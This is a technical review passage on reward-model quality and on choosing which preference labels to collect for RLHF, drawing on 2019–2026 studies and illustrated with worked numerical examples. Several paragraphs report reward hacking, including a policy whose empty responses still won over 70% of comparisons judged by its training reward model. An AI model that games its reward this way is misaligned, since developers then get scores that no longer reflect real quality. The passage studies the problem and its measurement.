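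One explanation is the spread of scores across the responses that the current policy is likely to produce, which Razin and colleagues call reward variance. Suppose a policy gives two responses with equal probability. If they score 1 and 0, each is 0.5 from the average, and training shifts the policy strongly towards the better one. If they score 0.51 and 0.49, the ranking is the same, but each is only 0.01 from the average and the shift is 50 times weaker. Rescaling the scores does not necessarily solve this, because a reward model may spread its scores widely over responses that the policy almost never gives. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in inverse proportion to the cube root of the variance. A thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times longer.

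Their experiments also show how the source of the labels affects a reward model. They trained five reward models on labels from their stand-in for the human, replacing a different share of an existing dataset with pairs of the policy's own responses for each model.

| Share of pairs from the policy | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the existing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
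| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |

A developer who tested these models only on the existing dataset would choose the first one, which had the lowest variance and was the least accurate on the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, where the policy earns high scores without producing better responses.

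After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy correlated at −0.28 when measured on the policy's responses and at −0.51 on the existing dataset. These negative correlations partly reflect the deliberately built, perfectly accurate model, so they do not mean that accuracy is generally harmful. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

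### Why a correct reward can slow training

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) extends this work by sorting reward errors by their effect on training. In one of its simulations, the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all others have −1. If the mediocre response is much more likely at the start, a policy trained with the correct rewards first concentrates on it and then moves very slowly towards the best one. Lowering the mediocre response's score to −1 is a large error, but it lets the policy move directly to the best response.

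Other errors make little difference. Giving a response the wrong score is usually harmless if that score is below the policy's current average, unless the response is actually the best one. Errors about very unlikely responses also have little effect, although the guarantee requires these responses to be exponentially rarer the longer training runs.

Shang and colleagues used these results to design a harm-aware accuracy measure, which does not count a ranking error if every rejected response scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the true reward. The new measure usually predicted the training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. A developer still cannot reliably tell which reward model will work best without training a policy with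 each one.

These results also show a weakness in the SPO loss, which assumes that the optimizer will find the best decision for the predicted rewards. Razin and colleagues' perfectly accurate reward model always ranks the best response first, so its SPO loss is zero, yet training with it improved the policy slowly. A decision-focused loss for RLHF would have to account for the policy that training reaches in the time available.

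Other recent experiments show similar problems. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same language model separately with two reward models that had similar benchmark scores. One policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed, even though both earned steadily higher rewards. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge with 8 billion parameters was accurate on a fixed test but gave almost the same score to all four answers in each group. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters separated the answers more clearly and produced the best policy. The comparison of scores covered only eight groups per judge, so it suggests but doesn't establish that the clearer separation explains the better policy.

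*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) shows why a better reward model may have only a limited effect on training. Its reward model's stated probabilities were about twice as close to the policy's actual accuracy as a standard judge's, and they stayed reliable as the policy changed. The model also ranked answers better, but this affected only a minority of training updates. In the rest, both it and the judge gave the policy almost no usable signal.

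### Where accuracy helps, and the cost of specializing

Accuracy is a much better target for best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the scores, not their spread. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. This fits the high correlation between benchmark accuracy and best-of-N results in *RewardBench 2*.

A reward model that works well with one optimizer may fail with another. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compared three reward models that performed similarly in best-of-N sampling. In PPO training, two of the three soon led to reward hacking and worse responses.

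The best reward model also depends on the starting policy, as Razin and colleagues found when they tried four public reward models on several language models. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own scores, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise as much. In *RewardBench 2*, policies often failed to improve when the reward model came from a different line of models, even if it had one of the highest benchmark scores. *RewardBench 2* therefore recommends copying the training recipe of a successful reward model instead of using the model itself. A developer who specializes a reward model to one policy and optimizer may have to refit it if either changes, possibly paying for new labels on the new policy's responses.

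## Selecting feedback for language models

Calculating EVOI exactly is impractical for a large language model, because even one prompt with 16 responses has 120 pairs to compare, which would take 240 training runs. Developers therefore use scores that take less compute. Some limit questions to the policy's current behavior, while others use the policy's probabilities or the disagreement among reward models. In 2026, researchers reported conflicting results on whether such scores do better than choosing pairs at random.

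### Asking about current behaviour

The simplest substitute is to ask on-policy questions, which are about behaviour the current policy produces. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) studied simulated robots that learn from a replay buffer, a store of past behaviour. The usual selection rules draw clips from the whole buffer, including those from much earlier policies. In a small navigation task, clips chosen at random or by ensemble disagreement typically lay outside the area the current policy visited. In three walking and running tasks, the current policy was also unlikely to take the actions shown in clips chosen by disagreement.

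Hu and colleagues call their remedy query-policy alignment. It picks pairs of clips at random from the most recent runs, usually the last ten, and needs only one reward model. It also draws half of the policy's training data from those runs, so the policy learns more from situations that people have just judged. To train the reward model, it cuts each labelled pair into 20 shorter pairs. The table compares it with PEBBLE, an established method that Hu and colleagues ran with disagreement-based queries. Simulated labellers answered the queries.

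| Task and number of labels | PEBBLE | Query-policy alignment | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking, 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running, 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walking, 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid, standing, 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |

The scores are averages over five runs, and some varied widely between runs. For the quadruped, both methods had a standard deviation of about 300, so the difference between them is uncertain. Changing only how PEBBLE chooses questions also improved it considerably on the three walking and running tasks, so the other two changes do not explain the whole gain. The method also did better with 100 real preferences from two people on the running task.

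A simple bound helps to explain the result. If the reward model's average error on the current policy's behaviour is $\epsilon$, the average error in that policy's estimated return is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and $\alpha$ is the error from estimating returns with limited data. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an average reward error of 0.01 contributes at most 1. Errors elsewhere do not enter the bound. But the bound covers only how well the system evaluates the current policy, and a better policy may behave quite differently.

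Performance fell when Hu and colleagues drew 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole buffer. They concluded that exploring more widely with queries can waste feedback. However, the buffer contains only behaviour from earlier policies, so the experiment mainly shows that asking about old behaviour lowers performance. It does not test questions about behaviour that no policy has produced. A developer might set aside some labels for those questions.

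On-policy selection is only a rough guide to a label's effect on the policy, since it could still choose a query about the cherry in the food-collecting gridworld.

### Which two responses to compare

Online training of a language model keeps questions on-policy automatically, because the model generates new responses just before each round of labelling. The developer still has to decide which responses to pair. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that taking both responses from the current policy can miss an important comparison.

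In their example, response A has a true reward of 1, while B and C have rewards of 0. The optimistic training algorithm favours responses that could turn out to be much better than A, so it generates B and C, and people compare the two. These comparisons never reveal that both are worse than A, so the policy keeps generating them. Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, the policy can remain at least 0.5 below the best achievable value for an exponentially long time. This time grows with the range of possible rewards divided by the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If this ratio is 10, it is about 11,000 rounds.

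Always comparing new responses with those of the starting model is also unreliable, because if the starting model's responses are much worse, people will nearly always choose the new one, and their choices will then provide little information. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of pairing responses. After three rounds, the average reward was 0.21 when both responses came from the current policy, and −2.63 when one came from the previous policy and the other from the starting model. This supports the warning about the starting model, but the experiment did not include Li and Yan's pairing.

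### Scores from the policy itself

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats changes in the model's own probabilities as a reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is a constant. A response has a high implicit reward if training has made it more likely. Putting the implicit rewards of two responses into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the policy's implied preference between them.

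Muldrew and colleagues used these quantities in Active Preference Learning (APL), which they proposed in 2024. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, describe two steps. The first generates $M$ responses to each prompt and keeps the prompts with the highest estimated entropy:

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \pi(y_m \mid x)$$

The second selects the pairs with the largest implicit reward margin, $|r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)|$.

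High entropy means the policy could respond in many ways, but the differences between those responses may be unimportant. Estimated entropy also tends to grow with response length, so a request for an essay can outrank a short medical question where a mistake would be more serious.

The second step favours pairs where the policy has a firm preference. The size of a DPO update depends on the gap between the policy's implied preference and the label. If the policy gives one response a 95% chance of being preferred, the gap is 0.05 if the label agrees and 0.95 if it disagrees. For an evenly matched pair, the gap is 0.5 either way. Based on this gap alone, the confident pair gives a larger average update only if people disagree with the policy more than half the time. APL's margin rule therefore helps catch confident mistakes but wastes labels when the policy's firm preferences are usually right.

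*ActiveDPO* (2025) scores pairs using the policy's gradients, which show how a label would change its parameters. In each round, the latest policy generates responses, the method selects a batch of pairs for people to label, and DPO updates the policy. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, describe the score as a measure of how new the direction of change is:

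$$\text{score}(z) = \sqrt{\phi(z)^\top V^{-1} \phi(z)}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_i \phi(z_i)\,\phi(z_i)^\top$$

Here $z$ is a pair of responses and $\phi(z)$ is its gradient, compressed and scaled to a length of 1. The matrix $V$ records the directions of the pairs $z_i$ that the method has already selected, and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. If $\lambda = 1$ and three earlier pairs have the same direction, another pair in that direction scores 0.5, while one in an unrelated direction scores 1.

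A new direction is not necessarily useful, because the policy may already match the label. Vu and colleagues therefore multiply the novelty score by $|q - p|$, where $q$ is the policy's implied preference for the first response and $p$ is the estimated probability that the annotator will choose it. Averaged over the possible answers, the DPO gradient is proportional to $q - p$. If both are 0.9, the expected change is zero. If $q$ is 0.9 and $p$ is 0.3, the factor is 0.6.

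This score comes closest to the expected policy change discussed earlier and shares its main weakness, which is that a large change is not always a large improvement. Another weakness is that the score is zero when $q$ and $p$ are both 0.5, even if the estimate is 0.5 only because nobody has labelled anything similar.

### Disagreement among 100 reward models

Google DeepMind researchers went back to disagreement between reward models, but applied it to new on-policy responses. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma language model with nine billion parameters. For each prompt, the current policy writes 16 responses. An ensemble of 100 reward models then predicts the choice for every pair, and the method asks about the pair with the most variable predictions:

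$$\max_{y,\,y'}\; \text{Var}_{k}\left[P_k(y \succ y' \mid x)\right]$$

where $P_k$ is the prediction of ensemble member $k$.

The ensemble's members share one large network, and each adds only small networks on top, so together they increase the number of parameters by less than 5%. Like the last-layer approximation described earlier, the ensemble omits uncertainty in the shared network, and Asghari and colleagues leave modeling it to future work.

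In one example, the prompt is to classify a comment about water intake as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least variable prediction was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the most variable prediction was "positive" and "Neutral.", so a label would show which reading of the comment is right.

The experiment compared four training methods:

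1. Offline training collects all the labels on the starting model's responses.
2. Periodic training retrains the reward model and policy after every 25,600 labels and uses the new policy to generate the next responses.
3. Online training updates both after every 64 labels and asks about a random pair from the 16 responses.
4. Information-directed exploration also trains online but asks about the pair with the most variable predictions.

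With fewer than 20,000 labels, the fourth method matched offline training with 200,000. This tenfold reduction comes from both online training and question selection. Comparing the fourth method with the third isolates the effect of selection most closely, because both generate the same number of responses and update equally often. Asghari and colleagues plot the third method's results separately and conclude that online learning and exploration each bring enormous gains, but they do not report how many labels selection saves compared with random on-policy pairs.

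Part of the gain also comes from preventing a common failure of online training, in which performance collapses after some number of batches. The usual training signal for a response is its predicted chance of winning minus 0.5. If one response has a 70% predicted chance of beating the other, their signals are 0.2 and −0.2. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive constant to both. With a constant of 0.05, the signals would be 0.25 and −0.15. This prevented the collapse without lowering the learning rate.

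Their projected 1,000-fold saving is much less certain. It estimates that one million labels with their method would match one billion with offline training. The offline runs stopped at 200,000 labels, so this extends their curve by a factor of 5,000. The projection uses the formula

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $w$ is the win rate against the starting model after $n$ labels, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. If $b$ were 0.1, ten times as many labels would close only 21% of the remaining gap to a 100% win rate. On such a flat curve, a small error in the predicted win rate becomes a large error in the number of labels.

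The labels were also simulated. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback answered the questions and later judged the policies. The prompts came from an internal collection that Google routinely uses for post-training, but the paper describes a research experiment, not the training of a released model.

### Why the scores choose different pairs

An invented example shows how much these scores can differ. A developer can ask about one of four pairs. "Novelty" is the ActiveDPO score, and the estimate $p$ is the average ensemble prediction.

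| Pair | Policy's preference for the first response | Ensemble's predictions | Novelty | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | All 95% | 0.5 | APL's margin |
| 2 | 50% | Half 90%, half 10% | 0.5 | Variable predictions |
| 3 | 60% | All 60% | 1.0 | ActiveDPO |
| 4 | 90% | All 30% | 0.8 | Expected gradient |

The best choice depends partly on how the developer trains the policy. In pair 4, the policy favours a response that people would probably reject. A developer using DPO needs a label to correct this. A developer with a separate reward model may not need one, because all 100 members already predict the right answer and further training against them can correct the policy. For that developer, pair 2 is the only one where a label would resolve uncertainty about the reward.

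None of the four rules accounts for how much is at stake. Pair 2 might be two greetings that differ slightly in tone, or two answers about a drug dose. An EVOI calculation would assign different values to these two cases.

### Finding the decisions that change an outcome

When a language model works as an agent on a task with many steps, a developer can observe some of the consequences of its actions directly. *SynAct*, by Amazon researchers Liu, Li and Klinkner (2026), has an agent attempt each task eight times and identifies points where different attempts reached the same situation but took different actions. It scores each point by the mutual information between the action and the final outcome.

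If four attempts take one action and four take another, and each action always leads to its own outcome, the score is 1 bit. If all eight end the same way, the score is zero, even though the actions are still evenly split. This resembles the earlier distinction between states that separate two policies and states that every policy visits.

The calculation does not require knowing which outcome is correct, so it works even when every attempt fails, but it can also give a high score to a choice between two equally bad results. An expert reviews the highest-scoring decisions and writes a short rule for the agent, whose parameters stay fixed. Accuracy rose in all 16 combinations of four benchmarks and four models, by an average of 11.7 percentage points. Selecting decisions by score also worked better than selecting them at random with the same budget. The expert in these experiments was another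 AI model, and the researchers did not retrain the agent, so the results do not show how well the score would work for selecting RLHF labels.

### Selected pairs against random pairs

Oh and colleagues compared APL with randomly chosen on-policy pairs on four language models with up to seven billion parameters. They trained the models with online DPO for harmlessness, helpfulness or following instructions. Automated judges, ranging from a weak reward model to GPT-5, supplied the labels.

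Across 27 combinations of model, task and judge, APL had the higher average win rate in 10 and random selection in 17. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. When GPT-5-mini supplied the harmlessness labels, random selection led for all three models tested, by 3 to 19 percentage points. One cycle of choosing questions and updating the policy took 181 seconds with APL and 9 seconds with random selection.

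APL seemed to help most when training was unstable. In the harmlessness task, random selection lowered Gemma-2B's average score on general capability benchmarks by 9.6 points under one judge and 12.4 under another, while APL hardly changed it. But APL did not reliably prevent such losses. Average benchmark accuracy fell by more than nine points in three of the 27 combinations with APL, compared with six with random selection.

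Later comparisons also found little benefit from the older scores. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, tested APL on three models with seven billion parameters. APL's win rates on three benchmarks ranged from 0.1 points below to 0.6 points above those of ordinary online DPO.

Their own method uses additional automated scores for qualities such as correctness and clarity, and learns from past choices how a user trades these qualities against each other. It discards any response that is clearly worse than another under every learned trade-off, then asks about a pair that the trade-offs rank differently. This raised win rates by 1.0 to 1.9 points over ordinary online DPO. Other selection rules gained less with the same additional scores, so the scores do not explain the whole improvement.

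Vu and colleagues compared several methods on datasets with two to five objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, giving each method 1,800 labels. ActiveDPO achieved a higher average reward than random selection in only one of nine settings. In one of the other eight, the policy trained with ActiveDPO won 41% of comparisons with its own starting model, compared with 66% for random selection. ActiveDPO was designed for a single objective, which may partly explain these results. The method based on expected gradients had the highest average reward in all nine settings, although most of its leads were small. Vu and colleagues report variation over three evaluation seeds, which does not show how much the results would change if they trained the models again.

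The table sets these results side by side.

| Study | Selection rule | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Variable predictions | Offline training | Same win rate with a tenth of the labels |
| Oh and colleagues | APL | Random on-policy pairs | Higher win rate in 10 of 27 settings |
| Zhang, Huang and colleagues | APL | Random on-policy pairs | Win rates 0.1 points lower to 0.6 points higher |
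| Zhang, Huang and colleagues | Disagreement between trade-offs | Random on-policy pairs | Win rates 1.0 to 1.9 points higher |
| Vu and colleagues | ActiveDPO | Random on-policy queries | Higher average reward in 1 of 9 settings |
| Vu and colleagues | Expected gradient | Random on-policy queries | Higher average reward in 9 of 9 settings |

The tenfold saving and the failure of APL are compatible, because the first comparison includes the benefit of online training and the others do not. Asghari and colleagues also use a separate reward model, which can generalise from one label to many new responses. They could not get competitive results without one, whereas the other studies in the table all used DPO, which does not have one. The selection rules are also nearly opposite, since APL favours firm preferences and the DeepMind method favours unsettled ones. The poor results for APL are therefore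 weak evidence against selection by ensemble disagreement.

### How to test a selection rule

A fair test has to isolate the effect of choosing which pairs to label. Both arms should start from the same model, use the same prompts and generate the same number of responses from the current policy. One arm then collects labels on selected pairs and the other on random pairs. Repeating the comparison with offline training would show whether selection still helps when the responses come from the starting model. The developer should compare the trained policies at several label counts, because a rule that helps with the first 1,000 labels may make no difference after 20,000.

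Equal numbers of labels do not make the total cost equal. If selection reduces the number of labels from $n_{\text{random}}$ to $n_{\text{selected}}$ without making the policy worse, it saves money only if

$$c\,(n_{\text{random}} - n_{\text{selected}}) > \text{cost of the extra computing}$$

where $c$ is the price of a label. Suppose selection reduces 10,000 labels to 8,000 and adds $2,000 of computing. At 5 cents per label, it saves $100 and is not worth using. At $50 per label, it saves $100,000. A second comparison should give the random arm the same computing budget, which it could spend on longer training or a larger reward model. Without this, selection may get the credit for what extra computing could have achieved anyway.

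The judge that evaluates the policy should be different from the one that supplied the labels. As Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on labels from a safety reward model, its responses became shorter. After 500 steps, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the same reward model gave the policy a win rate above 70%. Asghari and colleagues also used the same simulated labeller for training and evaluation, so their win rates could include gains from exploiting its errors. Vu and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also reporting win rates from GPT-4o.

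A separate judge can still miss damage to abilities that its prompts do not test, so the developer should also check general capabilities. The experiments by Zhang, Tang and colleagues come closest to meeting these conditions, although their method changes which responses the policy learns to generate rather than which pairs people label. The method adds a bonus for responses unlike those in earlier comparisons. On AlpacaEval 2, which uses a different model as the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the bonus had a win rate of 41.6%, compared with 36.1% for ordinary online DPO. Scores on four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks were 0.2 to 1.3 points higher.

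The developer should report each training run separately, because an average can hide a collapse. With random selection, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points over three runs, with a standard deviation of 15.9, which is consistent with one run losing about 28 points and the other two barely changing. None of APL's three runs collapsed, but three runs are too few to show that it is safer. If a third of runs collapsed under either rule, three APL runs would still all avoid collapse about 30% of the time.

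At least part of the test should use human labels. These language model studies all used automated labellers, which can answer thousands of questions without tiring. A pair on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees may also be difficult for a person, who could take longer or make more mistakes. A rule that saves labels in simulation could therefore save much less of people's time.

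## Planning batches, allowing for noisy annotators and deciding when to stop

Most of the rules described so far are myopic, meaning that they value each label as if it were the last. They can go badly wrong when a single answer is too unreliable to change the policy but several together would. They also rely on assumptions about the annotators, such as how often they are right and what they look for when comparing two behaviours.

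### When one label is worth nothing and two are not

In the earlier example, policy A returns 10 under H1 and 0 under H2, policy B always returns 5, and H1 has a probability of 0.6. A label that is right 60% of the time gives about 0.028 bits of information about which policy is better, but it doesn't raise the expected return, because even after an answer of H2, A's expected return is 5, the same as B's.

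Now suppose the developer asks two people whose mistakes are independent. With probability 0.24 they both answer H2, which lowers the probability of H1 to 0.4 and A's expected return to 4. Switching to B then gains 1, so the pair of labels is worth 0.24. After any other pair of answers, the developer keeps A. Larger blocks are worth more:

| Labels in the block | Value of the block | Value per label |
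|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| 16 | 1.01 | 0.06 |

The third label adds nothing because it can at most make the two policies tie. A myopic rule would stop before collecting even the first label, although perfect information is worth 2.0.

The same problem arises with two different questions. Boutilier, Zemel and Marlin (2012), in *Active Collaborative Filtering*, warn that myopic EVOI cannot discover a pair of queries whose answers would change a recommendation only in combination. For example, a delivery robot's usual route returns 5. A new route returns 10 if the customer minds neither the noise nor the delay, and 0 otherwise. If the customer is 40% likely not to mind each one, independently, learning that they don't mind one of them raises the new route's expected return only to 4, so the robot would still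 take its usual route. Either question alone is therefore worth nothing, but asking both is worth 0.16 × 5 = 0.8.

Myopic EVOI can still work well in practice. In tests on film ratings, it improved recommendations more than random questions did. Asking about the films with the most varied ratings was hardly better than asking at random.

### The value of a little information

In 1984, the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz gave general conditions under which the first small amount of information has no marginal value. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, restate them for problems with finitely many possible states and signals:

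1. With no information, the same decision is best whatever the signal, and the best decision changes only gradually as the signal becomes slightly informative.
2. The probability of each signal changes smoothly as the amount of information rises from zero.

Under these conditions, the value of information starts out flat, so if information is useful at all, its value must rise at an increasing rate somewhere. In the A and B example, one label with accuracy $q$ is worth nothing when $q$ is at most 0.6 and $5(q - 0.6)$ when it is higher.

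The conditions often fail. If H1 had a probability of 0.5, A and B would be tied at the start, and even a label with 55% accuracy would be worth 0.25. The second condition also doesn't rule out a very rare but conclusive signal, which can violate the first condition.

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, shows that the result depends on how one measures the amount of information. If the amount is the average change in beliefs, even the first small amount has value when the decision-maker gets the most useful signal of each size, but small amounts are almost always worthless when they get the least useful one. Suppose a label has a 5.2% chance of proving H2 when H2 is true, and otherwise leaves beliefs almost unchanged. It carries the same 0.028 bits as the 60% label but is worth 0.10. It may therefore be better to pay for a specialist who seldom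 objects, but is always right to do so, than for an annotator who is slightly better than chance on everything.

Spreading a labelling budget thinly can waste all of it. With ten separate choices like the one between A and B, one 60% label on each is worth nothing, while two labels on each of five choices are worth 1.2. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* finds the same pattern when choosing among many identical options, where ignoring some completely is often better. It also shows that returns diminish once each option has been measured enough.

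### Valuing labels together

One remedy is to calculate the value of a block of labels on the same question. *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009) calculates the value of every possible number of measurements of an item and takes the highest, but makes only one measurement before recalculating. The extra computation grows only in proportion to the budget. *Selecting Computations* (2012) tested a related policy on a problem with 25 options, where it clearly outperformed the myopic policy, which soon reached a point where no single observation could change the final choice.

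Blocks of one question would still miss the robot's two questions about noise and delay. For 1,000 comparisons, checking every single label exactly takes 2,000 training runs, while checking every pair takes about two million, because there are roughly 500,000 pairs, each with four possible combinations of answers.

Lookahead also accounts for what the developer would do after each answer. Suppose a 60% label costs 0.10. Ordering two at once costs 0.20 and gains 0.24, for a net benefit of 0.04. But if the first answer is H1, a second answer cannot change the choice, so the developer needs a second label only if the first answer is H2. Ordering the labels in sequence therefore gives the same gain with an average of 1.48 labels, which raises the net benefit to 0.09. At a price of 0.15 per label, ordering both at once would lose money, but ordering them in sequence would still net about 0.02.

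*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) uses the term "dynamic value" for the value that takes all later choices into account. Calculating it exactly is generally as hard as solving the original problem, so in practice developers can look only a few steps ahead.

The developer can save computation by using information gain as a tie-breaker when each label appears worthless on its own. The 60% label would then qualify because it carries 0.028 bits. Only information about which policy is better should count. Otherwise the developer would ask about the reward that A and B share, which never affects the choice.

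Information gain is also easier to plan for because, if annotators' mistakes are independent, each answer usually adds less when the developer already has others. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) cites a result that, for measures with such diminishing returns, repeatedly adding the item that increases the total most achieves at least 63% of the best possible total for the same number of items. This guarantee applies to information gain and does not cover the policy's return. In *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014), Krause and Guestrin prove that decision value does not always have diminishing returns, since a decision-maker may need several observations before changing course.

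### Choosing a batch

Developers usually send questions to annotators in batches, because people can work in parallel and retraining after every answer is slow. If a developer picks the highest-scoring questions, many may be near-duplicates. In the earlier example of two delivery routes, one rating of the school reduced the variance of the difference in return by 3.2. A second rating of the school would reduce it by only another 0.36, while a rating of the market would reduce it by 3.2.

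Diversity rules avoid this by favouring questions that differ from those already in the batch. But they can discourage the repetition that A and B require, or fill the batch with varied questions that are irrelevant to the policy. A better approach is to add questions one at a time, scoring each by its effect on the difference between candidate policies, given the questions already in the batch. With the normal distributions used in IDRL, the developer can compute these scores before receiving any answers.

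There is little evidence on how much diversity helps. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, started with preference labels predicted by an AI model, replaced 20% of them with correct ones from the dataset, and compared several ways of choosing which to replace. BAL-PM, which combines disagreement between models with diversity of prompts, improved average label accuracy by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points over random selection. Disagreement alone did slightly better than BAL-PM. But this measure is unlikely to show much benefit from diversity, because each new label corrects only its own comparison, and the main reason to vary a batch is to help a model generalise from it.

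### Asking questions that people can answer

The reliability of an answer can matter more than the number of answers. In the A and B example, one label with 80% accuracy is worth 1.0, about as much as a block of 16 labels with 60% accuracy. A developer could therefore pay an expert many times the usual rate and still save money.

How reliably people answer also depends on the question. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) criticise volume removal, a popular method that selects the questions expected to rule out the most reward functions. When used to learn how fast a robot should move, it might select a hard choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. They prove that a choice between two identical clips maximises the method's objective, because the predicted answer is then as uncertain as possible. The same question scores zero under information gain.

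Fifteen people tested the two methods in two simulated tasks, and 12 people tested them on a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the simulated tasks, they were also less likely to find the options in those questions indistinguishable, and they preferred the behaviour learned from information gain.

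The study shows that volume removal selects unnecessarily hard questions. Information gain's questions may not be especially easy, since simulated users gave only slightly fewer wrong answers to them than to random questions. Adding an "about equal" option reduced wrong answers for both methods.

EVOI also favours questions that annotators are likely to answer correctly, as long as the developer estimates annotator accuracy correctly for each question. Using a single average accuracy would overstate the value of comparing two long technical answers and understate the value of an easy comparison.

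### Misreading what people mean

Even an annotator's careful answers can produce an inaccurate reward model if the developer is wrong about how people compare behaviour. Developers usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, it scrapes the wall and escapes. The first clip has the higher total reward, but most people would probably prefer the second.

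Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge a clip by how far its actions fall short of the best possible actions. They call this shortfall the clip's regret, which is different from the regret of a whole policy. They collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people about clips of a simulated delivery van. The regret model gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 57%, compared with 54% for the total-reward model and 50% for guessing.

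The difference affected policies mainly when labels were scarce. The regret model produced near-optimal policies more often than the total-reward model with about 18 to 90 preferences, but both always did with 181 or more. However, the researchers had collected some of the data specifically to help the total-reward model, which performed worse than a random policy without that data.

More labels do not always correct a wrong reward model. Suppose a van loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal. Adding 2 points to every step does not change the preferences that the total-reward model predicts between clips of equal length, but the van now earns 1 point per step and does best by never arriving. No number of these comparisons could distinguish the two reward functions, so the developer would need a different kind of evidence.

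The regret model has its own weakness, since it assumes people can recognise the best behaviour. The choice of preference model matters less for most language model training, where people compare single responses rather than long sequences of actions.

Another approach is to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, trained people to judge clips by either total reward or regret, with ten people in each group. Both kinds of training shifted people's answers in the intended direction, but only the regret training improved the learned rewards. When people moved to a new task, only those trained on total reward still showed a significant shift. The researchers suspect that having to calculate regret and learn a new task was too tiring.

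Rewording the question takes much less effort. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" produced a small but statistically significant shift in answers towards total reward. Asking which path showed better decision-making had no significant effect. In a task with random events, a question designed for a third model significantly shifted answers towards the regret model instead. Developers should therefore test a new wording on a few annotators before using it to collect thousands of labels.

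### Whose labels to buy

When people disagree, there may be no single true reward function, so the developer must decide how to weigh their interests before calculating what a label is worth. A rule that maximises average benefit may spend the whole budget on people for whom the policy is easy to improve.

Ding and colleagues make this choice explicit. Their method estimates how wrong the AI's label is likely to be for each person and comparison, then buys the labels with the greatest approximate benefit:

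$$\frac{s}{M} \times w \times (U + 0.5)^{\rho - 1}$$

Here $s$ is the expected error of the AI's label, $M$ is the number of comparisons per person, $w$ is the priority given to that person, and $U$ measures how accurate their labels already are, from 0 to 1. A lower $\rho$ gives more weight to people whose preferences the labels represent poorly. With $\rho = -5$, the same correction counts 59% more for someone with $U = 0.75$ than for someone with $U = 0.85$.

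With $\rho = 1$, doubling the priority of a randomly chosen tenth of people directed more than a third of the budget to them. Their label accuracy score rose by 9 to 10 percentage points, while the overall average and the score of the worst-represented people fell. With $\rho = -5$, the same doubling raised the chosen group's score less, by about 4 points, but lowered the overall average by only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

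These priorities had much less effect on the trained policy. On the two datasets used to compare four settings, each measure of how well the policy predicted preferences varied by at most 0.13 points between settings. How labels were chosen mattered more. With 20% of the labels bought, the new method achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement available from using correct labels throughout, compared with 50% to 59% for BAL-PM.

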